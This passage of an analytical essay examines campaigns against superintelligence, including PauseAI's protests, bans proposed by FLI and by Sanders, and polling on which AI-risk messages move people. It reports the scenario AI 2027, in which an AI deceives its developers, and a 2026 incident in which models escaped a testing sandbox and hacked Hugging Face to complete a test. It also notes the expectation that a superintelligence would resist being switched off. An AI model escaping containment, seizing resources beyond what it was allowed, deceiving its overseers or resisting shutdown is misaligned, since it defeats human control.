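These groups had far less money than the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the March letter. Politico reported in 2024 that Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had given the institute digital coins worth about $665 million in 2021. ControlAI had backing from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. PauseAI's British branch had some volunteers and a director who ran it largely by himself until 2025.

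### From six months to an indefinite ban

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors, among them the blogger Scott Alexander. *AI 2027* describes, almost month by month, the steps between today's chatbots and the end of the world, which most warnings about superintelligence skip. The scenario combines Good's intelligence explosion with office politics at an imaginary company called OpenBrain. The company builds AI systems that are good at programming, then uses them to speed up its own research. The next systems do most of the research themselves, and progress accelerates until people can't follow it.

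OpenBrain's staff then find evidence that their latest system is deceiving them, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. AI 2027 has an ending for each choice. If OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival, the machines eventually kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. If it slows down, people survive, but a handful of them hold an alarming amount of power.

The story gave readers a specific year, as Kurzweil had done, and carried the same risk of being publicly wrong. Kokotajlo already thought 2027 was slightly too early when he published it. The story also reached people whom technical papers never would. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it, and a film version by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, drew millions of views on YouTube. But neither the story nor the film came with a petition or a bill to support.

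In October 2025, a month after MIRI's book came out, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute's 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause and had not made public support a condition. More than 100,000 people signed the new statement, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The company heads who had signed the 2023 sentence about extinction did not sign this statement.

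Organisations then endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, which its website describes as a declaration for "keeping humans in charge" of AI. The endorsers predictably included PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, but also the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America endorsed it too.

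Unions and religious bodies could give the campaign access to members, meetings and mailing lists, which 100,000 separate signatures could not. Such access mattered in the Dutch missile campaign, where only people whom organisers had reached took part. These groups also have other reasons to worry about AI. An actor who doesn't want studios to copy her face, for example, can support keeping humans in charge without thinking about extinction. The broad wording probably helped to attract such groups, as Gerhards and Rucht would have predicted, but a union's endorsement doesn't show how many of its members would join a march.

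### What a small group got from Parliament

In *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), the director of PauseAI's British branch reviews a year in which he spent most of his time on the group. At the start of that year, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. In reply to a commenter, he estimated that about 20 volunteers gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes and that perhaps 100 people would come to events fairly reliably.

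Even so, in August 2025 the group got 63 British politicians to sign an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments by not letting the government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next model, Gemini 3 Pro. Miller mentions the sequence but doesn't claim that the letter led to the early access, which Google may have planned anyway.

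In December 2025 PauseAI helped bring about a parliamentary debate on AI safety. It sent every MP a memo for the debate and drafted some of the speeches. Miller believed three MPs had used the group's notes. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later proposed an amendment written by PauseAI to a cybersecurity bill. Only two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff attended a screening in Parliament of a documentary about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024.

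These are small results, but 20 active volunteers achieved them. The politicians' letter also made a narrow request that the company could easily grant. No legislator could grant a worldwide pause, so PauseAI hoped to build something much larger to achieve one.

Miller described two ways it might happen. The group might become a lobby with 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 20 for each MP. Or it might become a mass movement, whose protests would keep doubling in size every seven months until an AI disaster, serious but well short of extinction, frightened the country. A million people would then march in London, and the prime minister would have to open negotiations for a pause.

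The commenter, who thought PauseAI deserved funding, estimated the probability of the mass movement. He gave a 50 per cent chance that the doubling would continue, 10 per cent that there would be such a disaster and 10 per cent that the government would then act, which multiply to 0.5 per cent. Miller replied that the last two events are not independent, because a government would be fairly likely to act after a disaster, and that he would put the chance of a disaster at 30 per cent. If "fairly likely" means one chance in two, the result is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent. That is about fifteen times the commenter's estimate, and most of the difference comes from how likely each thought a government was to act after a disaster.

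Miller relies mainly on AI companies' progress to bring PauseAI new supporters. He writes that PauseAI does not need to persuade more of the public to worry, since other organisations spend heavily on that and people will worry more as AI advances. In his view, PauseAI needs to be easy to find when people start worrying, and its name needs to state its demand. He is also willing to begin with fears that are easier to picture, such as losing a job or autonomous weapons, and then move on to the risk of extinction.

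His explanation for a smaller protest in February 2025 counts against the bet. Turnout was lower than the trend suggested, and he said he had been busy and put less work into it. He added that attendance always depends strongly on the work spent organising. If so, some of the growth he credits to advances in AI may come from his having gone nearly full-time.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped a "sandboxed testing environment", a computer system meant to keep them off the open internet, and had hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), the models were taking a test and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them complete it. Bostrom had warned that machines might gather resources in this way, but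 until then campaigners had mostly illustrated the danger with imaginary paperclip factories.

Days later, on a podcast released on 25 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." He recalled that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way", and expected it to be "hugely positive". ABC News told its readers that the singularity is the point where AI can improve itself and progress becomes rapid and hard to control. This definition is much closer to Good's idea than the one Morning Consult used in 2023.

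By November, "singularity" was respectable enough for a business magazine to use. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) appeared in a package called "Welcome to the Singularity", which printed Altman's views alongside Kurzweil's. Campaigners for a pause or a ban left that word to the optimists and used "superintelligence" in their statements, as Bostrom had in his book title.

Also in July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Their request for a way to slow development fell well short of a ban.

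On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger put his own estimate of the risk above 10 per cent within the next decade and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

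Within two days the post had over 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026) in *Fortune*. Others had said much the same before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million.

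Lichtenberg thinks the timing made the difference. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, people were still marvelling at ChatGPT. By September 2026, many Americans were already angry about data centres and electricity bills, and ready to believe the worst of AI companies. He also suggests an "availability cascade", described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can start almost by accident, perhaps because the right accounts shared a post early, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. On this account, Coxon's huge audience doesn't show that he was more likely to be right than Sharma.

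The two explanations are compatible. A third, which Lichtenberg treats as a detail, is that Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and gave a number, whereas Leike and Sharma had left their companies when they spoke. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that researchers may use "10 per cent" to express enormous uncertainty about something that has never happened. Outsiders heard it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety giving a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

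The estimate soon changed as people repeated it. Hubinger had written "within the next decade", but Foot's article in a London newspaper gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction "by the end of the decade". This combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date and shortens the time by more than half.

Forlini complained instead that Coxon's post left the public anxious without answering the most essential question, "What are we supposed to do about it?" In Snow and Benford's terms, he had given a diagnosis but no remedy. Other people already had remedies to offer, and Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI in the days after the post. Miller's bet seemed to be working, and he told the newspaper that "suddenly the message clicks".

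### How many came

On 15 September PauseAI protested outside Downing Street, the British prime minister's office. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) put Hubinger's estimate in the headline. In San Francisco, where many of the companies are based, only about two dozen people rallied outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference, nine days after Coxon's post (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

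A later American protest had wider backing. Irreplaceable, a non-profit launched in August by climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, organised a walkout across 50 cities and college campuses on 20 October. It demanded a freeze on AI development and rules from Congress. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, where one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". If turnout was similar elsewhere, some 1,200 people took part nationwide, though a single count is a poor guide to the rest.

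Protests in London did better throughout the year. On 28 February PauseAI had marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms AI already causes. PauseAI's press release (2026) put the turnout at more than 300 and called it the largest protest ever about AI. It also asked the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support one in principle.

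Estimates of that crowd vary widely. Pull the Plug said 500. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer for the climate group remembered "thousands". Miller said that he tries to count the most people present at any one moment, but that this crowd was too big to see all at once. The lowest figure is the most believable because it came from one of the organisers, who have good reason to exaggerate.

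PauseAI marched again on 21 November, from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, describes hundreds of marchers, placards calling AI the stupidest way to die, and speakers asking for stricter rules. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts turnout at around 1,000 and reports that PauseAI considered the march its largest rally so far.

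If attendance doubled every seven months, 300 marchers in February would have become roughly 720 by late November, so either report is consistent with steady growth. The effect of September is harder to see. If "tens of thousands" of new supporters means only 20,000, and all 1,000 marchers were among them, then one in twenty marched. It is normal for that many people to drop out between filling in a form and marching on a Saturday. But the group had just received the sort of publicity it had been waiting for, and its march was only somewhat larger than the earlier trend predicted. At the same rate, growing from 1,000 marchers to a million would take ten more doublings, or until the autumn of 2032.

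The march on 5 December had different organisers and a different subject. Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug called it the March Against the Machines, and hundreds of people followed giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg along the same route to Downing Street. One placard read "Stop AI before it stops us". The organisers' demands were more practical, and Mills describes them as state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres. In its invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug complains of misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and damage to the environment, and asks for democratic control of a technology now in the hands of big companies. People could register to march in a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc.

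Both kinds of London march that year drew hundreds of people, or about a thousand at most. The February march brought the two causes together, in equal numbers according to Miller. He was proud of this because people who worry about present harms had often seen talk of extinction as a distraction. Pull the Plug's spokesperson said in February that politicians were giving AI "the power to change our lives and hurt children", a complaint that doesn't depend on any forecast.

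### What officials said and what they did

Politicians adopted the vocabulary faster than the public joined street protests. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Lichtenberg counts Sanders's efforts among the reactions to Coxon, but Sanders and Casar announced the bill five days before Coxon's post. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, did respond to the post, calling the risk "scary as hell".

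The bill defines superintelligence very broadly. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The first part of the definition covers AGI, so the ban would apply to systems well below what Bostrom or Chalmers meant by superintelligence. Because AI already equals people at many tasks, a court might have to decide whether some existing products were illegal.

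Bernie Sanders and Casar have proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With 'Corporate Death Penalty'* reports that offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies what the text calls the "corporate death penalty". Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* reported that the two men had introduced the bill that day, but the announcement from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the legislation as "forthcoming".

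Sanders had tried another approach in March. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) begins with experts' warnings of catastrophe and uses them to justify a halt to building data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law.

President Trump changed his tone on AI several times. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November, Reuters reported, he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government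 opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

A politician can use the word "superintelligence" without accepting what campaigners want done about it. PauseAI uses it for something that nobody should build yet. Trump's task force could just as easily help the country build it first, and his remark about China suggests that he was thinking of the race to do so. The White House seems to have taken up Vinge's argument that a ban only lets someone else build it first more than the campaigners' answer to that argument.

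Adopted policy has been much more limited than the public debate. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which mainly concerns cybersecurity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it directed federal agencies to develop a voluntary framework under which companies would disclose their models to the government. Under an earlier draft, companies would have been asked to give access 90 days before release. The signed version shortened this to about a month, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports. Trump signed the order before the Hugging Face incident and three months before Coxon resigned, so the alarm in September can't have caused it.

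California had already adopted SB 53 in September 2025, a law that is compulsory, unlike the federal framework. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but it does not prohibit anyone from building any AI system.

On the day of PauseAI's September protest, Louise Haigh, the British prime minister's deputy, said that the government should "heed the warnings" of people developing AI and was ready to work with other countries. She did not commit it to a particular law. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further, Anadolu reports, calling for an AI act and an independent regulator. The government decides whether to propose a law that the committee recommends.

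In November, after Meta's chief said that superintelligence was arriving, a congresswoman asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to speak up before Congress regulated the industry. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) put her question under its headline.

### "Some bizarre marketing stunt"

From the start, opponents have accused the campaign of manufacturing alarm, though they disagree about who is responsible. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen divided the pessimists into naive ideologues and "self-interested opportunists", by which he meant company heads who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. Others suspect that the warnings are advertising, because calling a product dangerous enough to end the world implies that it is very powerful. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, and Axios reports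 that many people saw it as either a terrible blunder or "fear marketing".

Another version blames the protesters. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, mocked a "small but vocal contingent" that had marched on OpenAI and Anthropic in September. Small turnout is an odd criticism to make of a manufactured panic, because it suggests that any attempt to create one had little success.

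Coxon expected the charge of marketing and denied it in his post. He wrote that executives tend to tone down their fears in public to sound sensible, and admit them in private. Miller told Foot, "I wish it was a hoax," and called the suspicion "totally understandable," but said that many leading scientists took the risk seriously.

Andreessen's charge is somewhat plausible for the extinction statement of 2023, because the company heads gave up nothing by signing it and licensing rules might have suited them. It is much less plausible for PauseAI or StopAI, because no company profits from a ban on its next product. It also doesn't explain why the same company heads did not sign the 2025 statement, which would have required them to give up a great deal. The advertising theory is harder to test, because a warning can be sincere and still impress investors, and Anthropic's share sale went very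 well. But if Hubinger meant to sell shares, it was risky to tell buyers that the company had no plan for controlling its future product.

Miller also answered that climate campaigners have to ask people to use less energy, whereas PauseAI is "just asking not to develop the next generation of AI". That is a smaller sacrifice for an ordinary person in 2026 than *The Limits to Growth* demanded in 1972, but an enormous one for AI companies and for a government that thinks it is in a race with China.

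## Is a futurist scenario harder to campaign on than a concrete technology?

American voters decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres on 3 November 2026 and favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026). Less than three weeks later, PauseAI's march in London drew about 1,000 people at most. Opponents of data centres had many more victories than the campaign against superintelligence, even though that campaign had far more famous supporters.

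These figures can't show whether a scenario is harder to campaign on than a building, because voting takes much less effort than marching and the voters and marchers lived in different countries. Experiments on how people respond to each kind of message are better evidence. But many people who campaign on superintelligence already know it is the harder subject and have reasons for choosing it anyway.

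### Why a building is easier to oppose

A concrete technology such as a data centre has visible effects and neighbours who will suffer them. A campaign against it can win by persuading the council to refuse permission.

Campaigners against superintelligence may never know whether they have succeeded. If nobody has built it after ten years, the campaign may have prevented it, or it may have been harder to build than people thought. Supporters are harder to keep when they can't see what their work achieved. Partial victories also achieve less. A town that rejects a data centre keeps it out even if the next town accepts it, whereas a ban on superintelligence in every country but one might not protect anyone.

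In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) argued that debating imagined technologies was also a waste of moral effort. He criticised ethicists who argued about immortality, mind-reading machines and molecular factories before anyone knew how to make them. Their arguments start with an "if" about something that may never happen and move to a "then" about what needs attention now, and people forget the "if" along the way. It is reasonable to say that if doctors could stop ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. But some advocates went on to treat anyone who doubted the research as already complicit in murder, however unlikely the research was to succeed.

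Growth curves make it easier to forget that a scenario is conditional. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words on a computer by concentrating. The devices could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later. If progress continued at a similar rate, according to the minutes, they might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that no trend led from choosing letters to transmitting thoughts, because nobody knew whether a thought is something a device could find in a brain.

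He considered ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not waste on incredible futures while real developments need attention. He preferred how people had approached global warming. They first made sure the trend was real, then looked for ways to slow it, rather than calling for an ethics of life under water. He thought that ethicists who waited had eventually found a genuine problem in nanotechnology, the possible toxicity of tiny particles. The ETC Group had based its campaign about sunscreens and cosmetics on the same problem. Critics of "grey goo" stories later used his argument, according to CBHD's *Sci-Fi & Tech Assessment* (2016), a recorded talk on bioethics.

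Nordmann's argument is a good guide to where a small group should spend its time, but it depends on judging correctly which futures are incredible, and one of his own examples has aged badly. Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann compared this reasoning to that of creationists, who demand absolute proof from biologists and otherwise treat both sides as equally likely to be right. He was right that uncertainty doesn't make two outcomes equally likely, but anyone who took his advice would have ignored AI during the years when it was easiest to prepare for. He also said that people should look at current research programmes to see whether the "if" could come true. That was a reason to leave superintelligence alone in 2007, but it had become a reason to discuss it by 2026, when several of the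 world's richest companies were trying to build it.

"The singularity" is also hard to campaign on because the term has many meanings. In 2008 the transhumanist Michael Anissimov complained, in the comments on *Coming soon (or not)*, a post on Richard Jones's blog, that it had so many meanings that critics were attacking different things. Even some people who embraced the singularity couldn't say exactly what they meant by it. Anissimov meant only intelligence greater than a human's, and he wanted critics to address the ideas grouped under the term one at a time. Jones replied that the many meanings might show that the idea was incoherent, or that its supporters were projecting their own preconceptions onto it. Gizmodo has since called the word "a veritable Rorschach Test for futurists".

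Bundling the ideas also makes the whole scenario less likely to be true. Suppose a listener gives a 70 per cent chance to each of four independent claims: that machines will surpass people, that they will improve themselves rapidly, that molecular nanotechnology will work, and that people will merge with machines. The chance that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. Jones objected mainly to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology and said he could imagine a singularity without it. But Kurzweil had made it central to his version, so Jones could fairly count it against that version. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence have mostly avoided this problem by leaving out the other claims as well as the word "singularity".

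### Why the easier campaign may be the wrong one

If superintelligence will kill people, campaigning against data centres because they are easier to oppose would do little to prevent those deaths. Campaigners could win every demand about noise, water and children's chatbots, and companies would still be free to build superintelligence.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want to campaign on AI's present harms. They hope that public anger over cases such as teenagers' suicides will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for AI companies. Governments could then apply the same rules to much more dangerous systems. Their model is the environmental movement, which brought together people worried about dirty air, vanishing species and energy supplies. But they admit that a campaign might stall once it has won age limits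 or parental controls, which would calm the public without giving governments any more power over advanced AI.

Campaigners who wait for visible harm may also run out of time, like the owner of Kurzweil's lake of lily pads. If AI improves itself as Good described, the first harm that everybody can see might come too late for a campaign. Astronomers asked for a survey of asteroids before one had destroyed a city.

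In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies with the risk-management principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people equals eight million deaths on average, and few of the harms AI causes today come close to that.

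A huge possible death toll is a strong reason to investigate a scenario, but a weaker one for campaigning on it. Anyone can make a scenario seem more important by raising the number of deaths, and the grey goo scenario also involved everyone dying. Campaigners still have to show that the disaster is likely enough to matter and that what they propose would reduce the danger.

An incident short of a catastrophe may give campaigners a concrete example in time to use it. Supporters of each approach tend to assume instead that people must choose between a forecast and a catastrophe. In the Hugging Face break-in, people could see a machine do something its makers had not intended without anyone being killed. Campaigners can't count on such incidents, though, and a sufficiently capable machine might avoid being noticed.

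### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one version of this argument, in which such talk distracts people by increasing excitement about AI and investment in it. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made more people worry about extinction. But it accepts that technology executives who resist regulation, and offer to regulate themselves, could distract from current problems.

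Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings distract individual readers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

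The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. They raised the average rating of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They also raised, rather than reduced, the rating of AI's ability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase could easily be due to chance after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested.

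One result in the second experiment pointed the other way. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, the probability of a difference that large by chance was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within the range of chance. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction.

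In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than extinction. They rated the two about equally for impact, even though extinction would be far worse. Perhaps people don't use a ten-point scale to compare disasters of such different sizes.

The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments as support for a general rule that one worry about AI usually strengthens others. The small rises in concern about immediate harms fit that rule but were not reliable enough to prove it. The participants also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They read a handful of headlines once and didn't have to decide which campaign to join or where to donate.

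Governments might be distracted even if readers aren't, because ministers have limited staff and parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against the idea that individuals are distracted, but leaves open what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. Nordmann's complaint was mostly about professional ethicists, so experiments on newspaper readers don't refute it.

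### Which warnings make people want to act?

People can worry about both extinction and present harms and still find one a better reason to act. Trippenbach and colleagues tested this on 20 and 21 October 2025 with 1,063 Americans recruited through online panels. They wrote 18 short messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. This produced nearly 16,000 choices of each kind.

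Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups of respondents, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children scored about equally well, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording.

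This method is good at ranking messages because people can't call all of them important. But it can't show how persuasive any of them is, because one theme has to come last even if all six would work. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in a July 2023 YouGov poll. When a group at Harvard put the same sentence to 273 undergraduates there in 2024, only about 40 per cent agreed. So a large majority can agree with a message about extinction in one setting, and it can still rank below a message about jobs in another.

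The test also used only three messages per theme. One about an AI therapist did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about neutral. Better writing might have improved the score for extinction. The test also measured what people said would move them to act, and the Dutch petition against cruise missiles is a reason to be cautious about such promises. In separate focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore produce fewer letters to Congress than its score suggests.

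Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor result: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explain how people respond to AI. They argue that nuclear war still moved so many people in the 1980s because it was not abstract. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered the bombing of other cities. That is plausible, but they also credit *The Day After* with changing opinion, and the surveys of its viewers mostly don't support that.

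The same researchers' surveys in five countries suggest more public interest in large dangers. In June 2025, 57 per cent of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. In several polls the researchers cite, about 60 per cent were also concerned about losing control of AI. People seem to worry about all three to a similar extent, so extinction probably scores low because of what they think they can do about it, or how soon they expect it.

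A survey for the Institute for Family Studies, an American research group concerned with marriage and children, suggests that the wording of the demand matters a great deal. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 Americans when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. Seventy per cent of voters supported penalties if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69 per cent if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support was almost the same even though the first harm had already been in the news and the second was a scenario, perhaps because the question named a responsible company and a familiar punishment in both cases.

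### What changed after Hugging Face

Engagious, a message-testing firm, had an unusual chance to test a scenario before and after a real example of it occurred. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it.

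In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round in August, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They stopped treating talk of future dangers as scaremongering, and several brought up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

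Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no numbers and does not say how many people took part. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, adding an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood and replacing a complaint that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. The break-in was probably the most important change, given how people reacted to it, but the test can't separate its effect from those of the others. The test also doesn't show how long the horror lasted.

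The results still qualify those of Trippenbach and colleagues, who tested their messages nine months before the break-in. A theme that came last as a forecast might do better with an example. Engagious recommends starting with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the break-in, and discussing catastrophe last. This resembles Yudkowsky's old rule about future shock.

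In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about future disasters. One was a "kill switch" for turning off an AI in a crisis. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a separate June poll in which 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI. People can understand an off switch without understanding an intelligence explosion. The switch might not work on a superintelligence, though, since Bostrom expected such a machine to resist.

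### What campaigns on concrete issues have won

Opponents of data centres have won bans. On 3 November voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They also defeated 13 measures that favoured data centres, such as four in Wilmington, Ohio, that would have rezoned residential land for industry. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a plan to require a review of certain developments, including data centres. Six local votes earlier in the year had all gone against data centres too.

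The record of 40 out of 41 is impressive but slightly less sweeping than it sounds. Nine of the 40 measures were non-binding, and Bonatesta's breakdown puts 21 of the 41 in Ohio. Measures usually reach a ballot in places where people are already arguing about a data centre, so they don't show how a typical town would vote. Annenberg's national surveys are a better guide to that.

Voters opposed data centres for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists concerns about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also reports anger over pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been campaigning on this for years. Some of the campaigners therefore had experience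 and local contacts before most people had heard of ChatGPT, whereas PauseAI's founder had to start from nothing.

States have moved more slowly than towns. All three of November's local moratoriums were in Maine, but when the state's legislators approved a statewide one in 2026, the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a bill in June that included a one-year halt (French 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the country's first statewide moratorium by executive order (Data Center Watch 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). It stops new projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study the effects on the grid, water, air and climate. It can last up to a year, and its stated purpose is to protect the environment and the energy grid (ABC News 2026, *New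 York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*).

The order would do little to prevent superintelligence. A 49-megawatt data centre, just small enough to escape the order, could hold 35,000 of the most powerful AI chips of 2024, assuming each uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to own more than eight without international monitoring. A company could also build a much larger data centre in another state. This is the strongest evidence for the view that campaigns on concrete harms can succeed completely without reducing the larger danger.

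Parents have been spokespeople for children's safety campaigns. After the deaths of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, their families sued the companies whose chatbots the boys had used. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, when the Raine case became public. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, after staying close to zero through the open letters and the Bletchley summit. Search figures are volatile, however, and don't show what people wanted.

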